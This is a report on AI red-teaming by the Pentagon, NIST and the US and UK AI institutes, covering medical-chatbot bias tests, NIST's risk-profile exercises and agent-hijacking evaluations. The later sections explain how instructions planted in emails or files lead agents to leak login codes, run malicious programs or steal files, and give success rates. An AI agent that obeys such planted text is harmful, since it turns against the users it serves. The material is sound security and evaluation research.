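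DARPA could publish some of these figures without describing the attacks. Designers of other vehicles would need more detail, but many of the SABER results are likely to be secret. GAO found that secrecy had kept designers of new weapons from learning about flaws in older ones, so DARPA will have to arrange for cleared designers outside the program to see the findings.

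## A crowd test of medical chatbots for the US military

SABER's red team consists of attack specialists. In the fall of 2024, another part of the Pentagon instead asked military clinicians to look for faults in chatbots they might one day use at work.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon, sponsored the exercise as a pilot of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. The program collects small contributions from many people instead of relying on a few experts. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran the pilot in partnership with the Defense Health Agency, which provides the military's health care, and the program office that buys the military's health software.

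The program had begun with a contest open to the public. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), it ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, and started with open-source chatbots. In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, the winner, who writes as securingdev, recalls that the first 35 people to produce five valid examples of bias went on to compete for prize money. The medical pilot instead recruited volunteers from inside the organization that would use the product.

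### What the volunteers did

On January 2, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced that more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts had taken part in the test. They came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

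Most of the public information about the procedure comes from a spokesperson's answers in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). The organizers invited clinicians and analysts who had expressed interest, and told them to act out realistic situations with fictional patients, such as summarizing a patient's record or seeking clinical advice. They kept the participants anonymous and hid the names of the models, so that nobody would test a preferred brand less harshly.

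The Pentagon declined to name the models afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them ended up in a military clinic. The spokesperson disclosed only one kind of weakness, "bias related to demographics". The Pentagon has not published the number of findings for each model or use, their severity, how many were duplicates, or how many conversations the volunteers held. Eight hundred findings from 200 people is about four each, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of conversations. The word "potential" also suggests that experts had not yet confirmed all the findings.

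The organizers of a smaller civilian exercise published much more about it. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes how 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts for three versions of ChatGPT. The team later ran the same prompts on a fourth version, GPT-4o. Medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20 percent) inappropriate. About half of these contained factual errors and a third showed bias.

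Summaries of notes did slightly worse than average, with 39 inappropriate responses out of 172. In one case, the model stated that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent blood clots, although the note mentioned compression devices for this purpose near the bottom. Some of the bias appeared when the participants changed only a patient's race. The models included pain treatment in the plan for a white patient after a fall but left it out for a Black patient.

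All four models are now several generations old, and the participants were trying to provoke failures, so the 20 percent figure doesn't predict how often a current product would fail in a clinic. The kinds of failure are more likely to remain relevant, and the Pentagon could have published them without naming any vendor.

### How a complaint becomes a test

CDAO promised that the pilot would lead to benchmark datasets for evaluating "future vendors and tools". It has not explained how it would make them, but the work involved is fairly clear. Suppose a volunteer reports that a model's summary left out a patient's allergy to penicillin.

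Someone first has to check the report against the fictional record and sort it by use and type of failure. Chang and colleagues used four categories: safety, privacy, factual errors and bias. The missing allergy would count as a safety problem and perhaps also a factual error.

If another volunteer reports a missing allergy to latex, it is probably the same weakness, so the sorter would merge the two reports. It is worth keeping a record of the duplicates, because they give a rough idea of how much the crowd has missed. Suppose that the 800 reports describe 300 distinct weaknesses, and that only one person found each of 160 of them. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next report would describe something new at about

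$$\frac{160}{800}=0.20.$$

If one in five reports revealed a new weakness, that would be a good reason to continue the exercise, but if only one in a hundred did, more volunteers of the same kind would add little. The estimate doesn't cover weaknesses that this kind of volunteer would never come across.

Experts then judge severity, ideally without knowing which model gave the answer. The number of reports is a poor guide to severity, since 50 people may complain about long-winded summaries while only one notices that a summary left out an allergy. In the civilian exercise, six medically trained reviewers went through the responses again and added comments. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about the correct answer to a test item, which makes that item of little use for rejecting a product.

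The last step is to write test items that work on any product. The volunteer's conversation usually can't be replayed unchanged, because each question may depend on what the model said before. The writer might instead prepare a fictional record with the allergy in a realistic place and ask the model for a summary, which would pass only if it mentioned the allergy and didn't invent another. Further versions would change the drug, the length of the record and the place where the allergy appears. The testers would hide some of these versions from vendors as held-out test data.

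Testing for bias needs a different design, because an answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer for another patient. Each test item is a pair of cases that differ only in one trait, such as the patient's race, and reviewers have to choose cases in which that trait shouldn't affect treatment. A single pair is weak evidence, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose that a model gives consistent advice in 182 of 200 pairs. In the other 18, it recommends pain relief only for the white patient 14 times and only for the Black patient four times. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3 percent of the time. That is fairly good evidence of bias, and a requirement could limit the amount of bias measured this way.

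It makes sense to test several models, as the Pentagon did, and to keep prompts in the dataset even if all the models passed them, because a prompt that one model handles well may cause another to fail. In the civilian results, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, failed on 97 prompts. It passed another 81 that at least one newer version failed. A dataset made only from GPT-3.5's failures would therefore have missed 81 of the 178 prompts that exposed a weakness in any version, or 46 percent, though some of the 81 may be due to chance variation in the answers.

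*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar exercise by Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covering nine countries and languages, provided useful data for building benchmarks.

### No sign of the datasets

Nearly two years after the announcement, there is no public sign of the Pentagon's datasets or of a policy based on the findings. A spokesperson also told DefenseScoop that CDAO was writing a playbook to help other parts of the Pentagon run their own crowd tests, but it has not appeared publicly either. In August 2026, CDAO's web page on the subject, *AI Assurance*, contained only the words "Coming Soon". CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page offers a toolkit for generative AI and a glossary, but it is unclear whether the pilot influenced them.

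The datasets may exist but be private, which would be reasonable because developers can train on public datasets. Chang and colleagues published theirs, which helps other researchers but also allows such training. The Pentagon could still publish the number of items, the scoring method and the results for products it has bought without revealing the items.

It has had opportunities to use them. In August 2025, the program office that had helped with the pilot asked companies for "ambient listening" tools, which record a medical appointment and write up the notes. This is close to one of the two uses the volunteers had tested. Companies had two weeks to respond, and the office expected to make the first awards by September 26, according to HigherGov's *Program Executive Office, Defense Healthcare Management Systems (PEO DHMS), Commercial Solutions Opening* (2025). A ready-made test would have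 been especially useful on that schedule.

The resulting product, the Clinical AI Agent, uses generative AI to draft notes during appointments, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care* explains. The agency tried it at four medical facilities from October 31 to December 11, 2025. Defense Health Agency's *McChord Clinic improves healthcare experience with ambient listening technology* (2026) cites consistently positive feedback from the trial, town hall meetings and site visits. The agency then introduced the tool in military hospitals and clinics worldwide during 2026. Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) attributes this decision to the trial's success.

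The agency has also bought generative AI access for its whole workforce, including for clinical work, from the company Ask Sage, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Defense Health Agency inks contract with GenAI platform provider Ask Sage*. The agency is not publicly known to have used the pilot's findings in either purchase.

Feedback from clinicians is good evidence that a tool saves time and that people want to keep it, but much weaker evidence about demographic bias, the one weakness the Pentagon disclosed. A doctor who sees a draft note about one patient can't compare it with a draft about an otherwise identical patient of another race. The paired cases from a benchmark would have supplied this comparison.

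Upheaval at CDAO may help explain the lack of results. In August 2025, the Pentagon placed the office under its research and engineering chief. It had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DefenseScoop listed the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance among several senior officials who had left. That September, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025), by the pilot's leader, Matthew Johnson, still named crowdsourcing as one of three ways to test AI despite a shortage of qualified staff.

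Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy rejects "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and forbids models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. Officials might now hesitate to promote a dataset about demographic bias. But a chatbot that omits pain treatment because of a patient's race gives bad medical advice, so testing for this fits the strategy's demand for objective answers.

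The missing datasets matter more because the Pentagon's AI test manual excludes generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* notes that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It proposes that CDAO run a central collection of benchmarks and that products be tested before the Pentagon awards a contract. The medical findings would have been an obvious first entry in that collection, but no requirement or test is publicly known to have changed because of them.

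### Independent of the vendors

Many of the volunteers worked for the agency that would use the models, though none worked for the companies that made them. The program office that would buy such tools was a partner in the exercise. This red team was therefore not outside the program in the sense used for the Pentagon's cyber teams.

CDAO and its partners apparently chose the two uses, though they haven't said who picked the models. Within those limits, the volunteers could invent their own cases. CDAO sponsored the work, and its terms with Humane Intelligence are not public. As far as outsiders know, the volunteers could only chat with the models, not see their training data or internal settings. The findings went to the Pentagon offices involved. No recipient outside the department has been announced, and the public received little more than a total.

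Two things made this arrangement less worrying. The Pentagon described the uses as prospective, so there was probably no delivery date or favored product to protect. Anonymity also made it easier for a junior clinician to criticize a tool that superiors might like. But neither safeguards the handling of the findings after the test. An outside recipient would have been most useful at that stage, because they could have asked in 2025 where the datasets were.

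### What clinicians notice and what they miss

The strongest reason to have future users test a system is that they can catch errors nobody else would recognize. An engineer might accept the summary about blood clots because it reads well, but a clinician knows that the abbreviation for compression devices at the end of a cluttered note contradicts it. Clinicians also know which questions come up on a busy shift and which mistakes a tired colleague would miss.

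Kennedy and colleagues argue that developers' own red teams miss problems because they rely on the developers' categories of harm, know too much about what they are testing, or aren't diverse enough. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which gives them a stake in independent red teaming, but the argument is plausible, and it applies to buyers too. Military clinicians share training, guidelines and habits of writing notes. If they routinely underestimate a certain group's pain, they may see nothing wrong with a chatbot that does the same. People who volunteer to test AI may also be more comfortable with it than their colleagues.

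Patients were not a separate group among the testers. This matters little for summaries that a doctor will check, but it would matter a great deal if patients used the advisory chatbot themselves. For example, a pilot afraid of being grounded might play down a symptom, and a clinician writing a fictional case might not think to include that.

The volunteers were told to simulate ordinary work rather than imitate an enemy. Few clinicians would know how to hide text in a medical record to make a model omit something from its summary, or how to get a chatbot to disclose another patient's details. The pilot's 800 findings are therefore little evidence of how well the models would withstand a deliberate attack. Because the patients were fictional, the exercise also couldn't show what an attacker could reach once a chatbot has access to real records.

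A few security specialists working alongside the clinicians might fix this, but adding another 200 clinicians would not. The specialists would try to corrupt a record, and the clinicians would judge whether the resulting summary could hurt someone. The civilian exercise put clinicians and technical people on the same teams, but it too concentrated on the questions doctors would realistically ask.

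## NIST's red-team exercises and its list of generative AI risks

Humane Intelligence, which ran the Pentagon's medical pilot in the fall of 2024, organized two other exercises that season with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops technical standards and methods of measurement. One was an online contest that supplied red teamers for a NIST pilot program called ARIA. The other took place at a security conference in October, where red teamers attacked four AI products and evaluated a NIST document meant to help them do so.

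### A list of twelve risks

The document was the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST had published that July. It applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risks to systems that generate text, images or video. The profile describes 12 risks, including false statements, leaks of personal data, harmful bias and help with making weapons, and suggests about 200 actions to reduce them.

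The profile is voluntary and sets no pass marks, so it is closer to a source of requirements than to a requirement. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests turning the profile's proposed actions into objectives for red teams and criteria for accepting a product. This works only if readers of a risk's description agree on what counts as an instance of that risk.

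They would probably agree about a leak of personal data, because a chatbot that gives a red teamer a stranger's home address has failed. But the profile's "human-AI configuration" category includes treating a chatbot as a person, trusting it too much or too little, and becoming emotionally attached to it. A red teamer might get a chatbot to declare its love, but that wouldn't show whether ordinary users would become attached to it.

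### Two days in Arlington

The October exercise was part of CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues explain that companies applied to have their products tested and the organizers chose four. The organizers drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest and divided it into two groups. The red teamers tried to provoke failures in six of the profile's risk categories, then assessed how useful each category had been.

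The main public account of the results is Will Knight's August 2025 WIRED article, *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. The red teamers tested Meta's language model Llama, a platform from Anote for building and adapting models, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a tool from Robust Intelligence (since acquired by Cisco) that blocks attacks on AI systems. They got the products to produce misinformation, leak personal data and help with cyberattacks.

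Getting around the safeguards did not always take technical skill. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, one of the red teamers, who has a PhD in the humanities, recalls that ordinary language was often enough.

WIRED reported 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* repeats the figure. Neither NIST nor Humane Intelligence appears to have released a document confirming it. The Decoder also reports around 40 participants, ten more than the pool of top scorers, perhaps because its count includes others who took part.

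Even if the count is exact, it is as hard to interpret as the medical pilot's 800 findings, because the press accounts don't break it down by product or severity, or give the number of failed attempts. It shows that a few dozen people could find many weaknesses in two days, but not which of the four products was safest.

The report also found that some of the profile's categories were too poorly defined to be useful in practice. This was arguably its most valuable finding, because many companies use the profile. The press accounts don't identify the categories, but "human-AI configuration" is a plausible candidate because emotional attachment was among the risks the exercise covered.

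The organizers had expected a result like this. Kennedy and colleagues argue that popular lists of harms are too general for most red-team work, because what counts as harmful depends on where and how people will use a product. They designed the exercise partly in response to that criticism, so the result is less surprising than if they had held no prior view. Still, the red teamers had just tried to apply the categories to real products, which tests the categories better than reading them does.

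A precise test can start from a vague category. The profile's "information integrity" category covers misinformation, among other things. A buyer of an avatar generator could turn part of that category into a requirement that the product refuse to make a video showing a real election official announcing a false voting date. Testers could then write variations on the request, as in the earlier example of the missing allergy. Somebody would have to repeat this work for each kind of product, which may be why a general profile leaves it out.

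### Why the report did not appear

The red teamers' report was never officially published. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant points out that the timing was January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions."

Anonymous sources told WIRED that the report was one of several NIST documents on AI held back for fear of clashing with the new administration. Their account fits the AI Action Plan published on July 23, 2025, in which the administration later told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The profile has categories on misinformation, bias and environmental harm, so a report on how to test for such risks could have been unwelcome.

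But a source who had worked at NIST said that publishing had already become very difficult under President Biden. Some participants, who had no part in the decision, suspected that officials had become more interested in preventing AI from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that they wanted better relations with technology companies. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, did not respond to WIRED.

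There could also have been an ordinary reason. A report on weaknesses in four companies' products needs careful review, and the companies need time to fix them. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, so the new administration hadn't stopped all such work. However, that report labels the applications A, B and C and is mostly about television spoilers, recipes and travel plans, so it was unlikely to embarrass anyone.

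Political caution is the explanation with the most testimony, all of it anonymous. The ordinary explanation has become less convincing, because companies should not need nearly two years to repair a chatbot, and the criticism of the profile could have been published without details of the attacks. The Action Plan called for an AI "hackathon" in which academics would test systems for weaknesses, so the administration was not opposed to red teams in general.

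### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

The pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tested chatbots in three ways: with fixed prompts, with red teamers and with ordinary users. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications in total.

NIST gave the testers three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks, which, as the program's leader told AFCEA, a military communications association, it had selected from the profile:

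- One application had to discuss a TV series without revealing its plot, a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information.
- Another planned meals around a user's diet, which stood in for risks of personalization such as harmful bias.
- A third gave travel advice, to see whether it would confidently state falsehoods.

Using harmless substitutes let NIST open the contest to any adult living in the United States without asking strangers to extract dangerous information. But developers usually train models much harder to withhold instructions for weapons than to withhold the ending of a sitcom, so a model that gives away the ending might still refuse to give the instructions. The reverse is also possible.

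NIST (2025) defined failure more carefully than many red-team exercises do. It counted a violation if an application released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would fail.

For the fixed test, an engineer ran a script of three to eight prompts, depending on the task. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, while ordinary users tried to get the information they wanted. Both groups then filled in questionnaires. Experts read the conversations and marked faults. NIST converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk.

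The contest enrolled 457 people, but many fewer contributed to the published scores. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, used questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users, and expert judgments on 196 sessions. They published scores for three of the applications:

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
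| Red team | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. The travel planner did almost perfectly on the script, scoring zero for problems with basic function, quality and outdated information. In the red team's conversations, however, it scored between 2 and 3.2 on the same three points and had more rule violations.

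Ordinary users typically gave the TV guide only 4 for being helpful, complete and satisfying, when scores are converted back to the questionnaire's seven-point scale. The other tests mostly missed this problem. The typical user also strongly disagreed that the guide had revealed spoilers, but experts who read the users' conversations found some violations, and they found more in the red team's conversations. The guide may have been too cautious with people who asked ordinary questions, but still revealed spoilers to people who were determined to get them.

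The meal planner did much worse on scripted prompts than with people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed faults that the experts caught, the model may have had trouble with scripted prompts, or the script may not have resembled normal use. The first would mean that the users' good ratings are misleading, and the third that the script is a poor test. NIST could have checked these explanations by having the experts compare the planner's answers to the same request from a script and from a user.

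These comparisons are suggestive at best. The script for the meal planner had only eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that its high scores came from small samples. The overall score is the highest of the three, so the script alone determined it. An average would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30. Taking the highest score is sensible for safety, because good results on other tests shouldn't hide a serious fault, but one noisy result can then decide the overall score. NIST had no estimate of the uncertainty and warned against ranking the applications.

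Some of the measurements also don't seem to distinguish between the applications. For irrelevant or superfluous information, all three scored exactly 4.69 with the red team and either 7.41 or 7.42 with ordinary users. These scores may reflect the method more than the chatbots, because three different models on three different tasks are unlikely to be equally long-winded, and the experts made only 65 judgments in the category that includes this question. Greenberg and colleagues, however, present superfluous content as a recurring risk.

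The experts also had trouble deciding what counted as a violation. Across the pilot's 508 conversations, they made 741 judgments. They found a violation in 185, found none in 445, and could not tell in 111 (15 percent). In a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated", they found a violation in 49 of 267 judgments. If experts can't always tell whether a chatbot has broken a rule about TV spoilers, they will find it much harder to apply the profile's broader categories.

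### Independent of the products, but not of the profile

NIST doesn't sell chatbots, so its red teams were independent of the companies whose products they attacked. But for the profile, NIST was in the position of a program, because it had written the document and could decide what to do with a report that criticized it.

The companies chose whether to take part, which limited the choice of targets because a company that expected bad results could stay away. NIST set the tasks in the ARIA pilot, and the risk categories in October came from the profile, but within those limits the red teamers could attack as they liked.

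Humane Intelligence partnered with NIST, and they don't appear to have disclosed how they shared the costs. The red teamers qualified through an open contest, so probably few of them depended on NIST or the companies for their next job.

The companies controlled access. In the pilot, they gave NIST a connection through which testers could send prompts and receive answers. This was done under an agreement, listed in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, on the transfer of software, login details and data. The October red teamers also worked through a testing interface, but they could talk to the companies' engineers, who attended. This probably helped the companies learn about some weaknesses without waiting for a report.

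Nobody outside the government and the companies was entitled to the October report. Kennedy and colleagues still called the sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" a year after the event and two months after WIRED identified it as NIST. In their paper, they promise to discuss the results of the exercise but give none.

When a sponsor controls publication, the harm goes beyond a single missing report. Suppose half of all red-team exercises find something damaging, and sponsors publish 90 percent of the harmless reports but only 30 percent of the damaging ones. The damaging share of published reports would then be

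$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.9}=0.25.$$

Even if every published report were accurate, readers would conclude that red teams find serious problems half as often as they do. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many exercises took place.

Sponsors of red-team exercises should agree in advance to a deadline for publishing the report, perhaps 90 days after the companies receive the findings, and should remove only details that would help an attacker. If the sponsor missed the deadline, the red team could publish its own version. Red teamers should not have an immediate right to publish everything, because a sponsor can have good reasons to delay a report. NIST included part of such a rule in its design document for ARIA, where it planned to release the conversations after each series of tests.

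It also helps if the testers work for a body that the administration in power does not direct. GAO, which reports to Congress, covertly tested whether common AI platforms would help someone plan an attack. It completed its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on October 16 and released it on November 18. Freedom of information requests are a weaker substitute. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

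### What NIST changed afterward

NIST is not publicly known to have changed the profile because of the October exercise. Its report on the ARIA pilot still cited the July 2024 version 16 months after that version was published.

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment ("SI" stands for super intelligence). It is meant to replace the framework that the profile supplements, but it keeps the same four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A new framework will probably need a new profile. The comment period would be a good time to publish the red teamers' criticism of the old profile, so that companies don't have to discover for themselves that its categories are vague.

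NIST has made more changes to its test methods. In the pilot, it decided which questions would count toward the score only after the testing, which lets analysts choose, even unconsciously, the questions that produce a tidy result. It said it would decide this when designing future tests, and would work on measuring uncertainty and weighting some answers more than others. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. These changes came from difficulties with measurement rather than from any particular attack.

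Two other NIST projects could make red-team findings easier to reuse. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, describes how an organization can assemble a set of tests for its own purpose. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on data that only NIST supplies, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If that data stays hidden from developers, NIST could add variations on the red teamers' 139 attacks to it without publishing any of them.

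## Government institutes' red teams and tests of AI agents

NIST also houses the center that tests the most advanced AI models for the US government, often before their public release. It opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) notes. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests leading systems before and after release and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

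The US center, CAISI, depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said both agreements were "ongoing", with updated terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

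Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers find out how much the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Testers can't use these versions to learn whether the safeguards would have stopped that person, so a red team also has to attack the product as customers will use it.

### Hijacking an office assistant

Agent hijacking is possible because an agent's language model generally receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as a single input, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how CAISI staff and red teamers from AISI measured this risk.

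They started with AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent has an ordinary task from its user, such as listing the day's meetings, and comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

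The agent ran on the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. The red team then used a random selection of the user tasks in the office setting to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

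The red team had held out some of the tasks, so the 81 percent can't be due to attacks that worked only on the tasks the team had practiced on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a criminal might not need to know much about the victim's office. A criminal could also have practiced on the model, since anyone could buy access to it.

The model is now several generations old, and neither figure describes current products. The October 2024 version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. A buyer whose test plan allowed an attack success rate of up to 15 percent would have accepted it after the public tests and rejected it after the red team's work. The gap of 70 percentage points still supports the National Academies committee's warning about defenses designed for known attacks.

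### Twenty-five tries

AgentDojo, like many test sets, tries each attack once. Language models can respond differently to the same input, though, and a criminal who can send one e-mail can usually send 25. CAISI examined this with five harmful tasks:

- sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's login code
- sending a personalized phishing e-mail to everyone the user was meeting that day
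- stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

With one attempt each, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. With 25 attempts, the average rose to 80 percent.

This is a large increase, but it is much smaller than simple probability would suggest. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

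$$1-(1-0.57)^{25}\approx 0.9999999993.$$

Even low rates add up quickly when attempts are independent:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 25 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 57% | Over 99.99% |

The average of 57 percent must therefore combine cases with very different success rates. In the simplest mixture that fits, the attack never works in 20 percent of cases and works 71 percent of the time in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.8 × 0.71, or 57 percent, for one attempt and almost exactly 80 percent for 25. The real pattern was surely less tidy, but CAISI found that attacks succeeded far more often on some of the five tasks than on others. Running the malicious program was among the easy tasks, while stealing files had a low success rate.

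An attack with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail 25 times in a row only about 7 percent of the time. In most of the cases that withstood all 25 attempts, the attack therefore probably had a much lower chance of success than that, and repeating it further would achieve little. A different attack might still succeed, as the jump from 11 to 81 percent shows, so a test plan needs both repeated attempts and new attacks.

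### What to put in the test plan

CAISI drew several lessons for people who design tests, and each can be turned into a rule.

Testers should design new attacks specifically for each important version of a model. Rerunning the old attacks is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and shows whether an update has reopened a weakness, but only the new attacks give any idea of what a determined attacker could do. If a buyer wants to compare two versions fairly, the red team should also spend about the same effort on each, because a version tested for a day will look safer than one tested for a month.

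Results should be reported for each harmful task as well as on average. For example, invented success rates of 95, 90, 60, 30 and 10 percent for the five tasks, in the order listed above, also average 57 percent. If the developer cuts the first rate to 20 percent, the average falls to 42 percent, even though the agent has only become more resistant to sending a harmless e-mail. A requirement should set a separate limit for each task, with the strictest limits for tasks that could do the most damage. CAISI similarly argues that a low success rate for stealing files is no reason to ignore the danger.

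The plan should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. A requirement that no more than 5 percent of attacks succeed could still allow a 72 percent chance of a break-in over 25 attempts, as the table shows. The right number of attempts depends on how people will use the agent. An assistant that reads every incoming e-mail gives an attacker almost unlimited tries, but one that stops and alerts its user after the first suspicious message may give only one or two.

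The study changed a test, which few of the red teams in the earlier cases can be shown to have done. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo and adding tasks for dangers it had not covered: running an attacker's program, copying user data in bulk and automated phishing. They then released their version for others to use, though like any public test set, it will go out of date. A government catalog lists it as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

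The effect on requirements is less clear. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, and named hijacking among the threats. This could lead to guidance that buyers copy into contracts, but the request itself imposes no requirements.

### Nearly two thousand attackers

A small red team can think of only a limited number of attacks. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a public competition with $171,800 in prizes, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models, some of them unreleased, from eight developers, and worked in 44 simulated workplaces such as a shop or a medical office. AISI sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and coordinated the judging with the US center.

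Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Every model failed repeatedly. The average success rates, counted per session, were much higher when contestants hid the attack in something the agent would read than when they typed it to the agent directly:

| What the agent did wrong | Direct attack | Hidden in data (hijacking) |
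|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The overall rate was 12.7 percent. Dividing the successes by the number of attempts gives only 3.4 percent, because a contestant could make many attempts in one session. Both figures are valid, so the term "attack success rate" is ambiguous in a requirement that doesn't define what is counted.

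The count of successes may also be somewhat too high. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and people from the institutes reviewed difficult appeals. Contestants had good reason to appeal when the judge missed a success, but not when it credited one by mistake. The ranking of the models should also be treated with caution, because OpenAI's o3 entered the competition late, which Zou and colleagues say may have inflated its failure rate.

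The organizers then turned the results into a benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and workplace, 4,700 in all. With 22 models and 44 workplaces, this means that at least 940 of the 968 combinations had a usable attack. This is better evidence of how widespread the weakness was than the raw total of 62,000, which could have come from a few easy targets.

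On the benchmark, most models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the workplaces after one attempt, and in nearly all of them within ten. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. The benchmark shows whether a new model has the old weaknesses. Its percentages don't predict how often a real agent will be hijacked, because it consists entirely of attacks that had already worked. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the leaderboard private and refresh it with attacks from later contests.

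In these tests, there was little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and better at most tasks, but not correspondingly harder to attack. Buyers therefore can't assume that a more capable model next year will solve the problem.

A second competition led to a similar conclusion. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from early 2026, describes more than 250,000 hijacking attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models, which worked as coding agents, operated computers or used other software tools. The contestants hijacked every model at least once, but they made an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would probably have been hijacked. The differences between the models are more informative. Some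 were hijacked far more often than others, and again capability didn't consistently explain which.

Attacks that beat the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with a limited budget could therefore have the red team concentrate on the most resistant model and then try the successful attacks on the others. That would be a poor way to find weaknesses specific to one model, so the team should also set aside some time to attack each model directly.

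### Repairs in a day, and repairs that take longer

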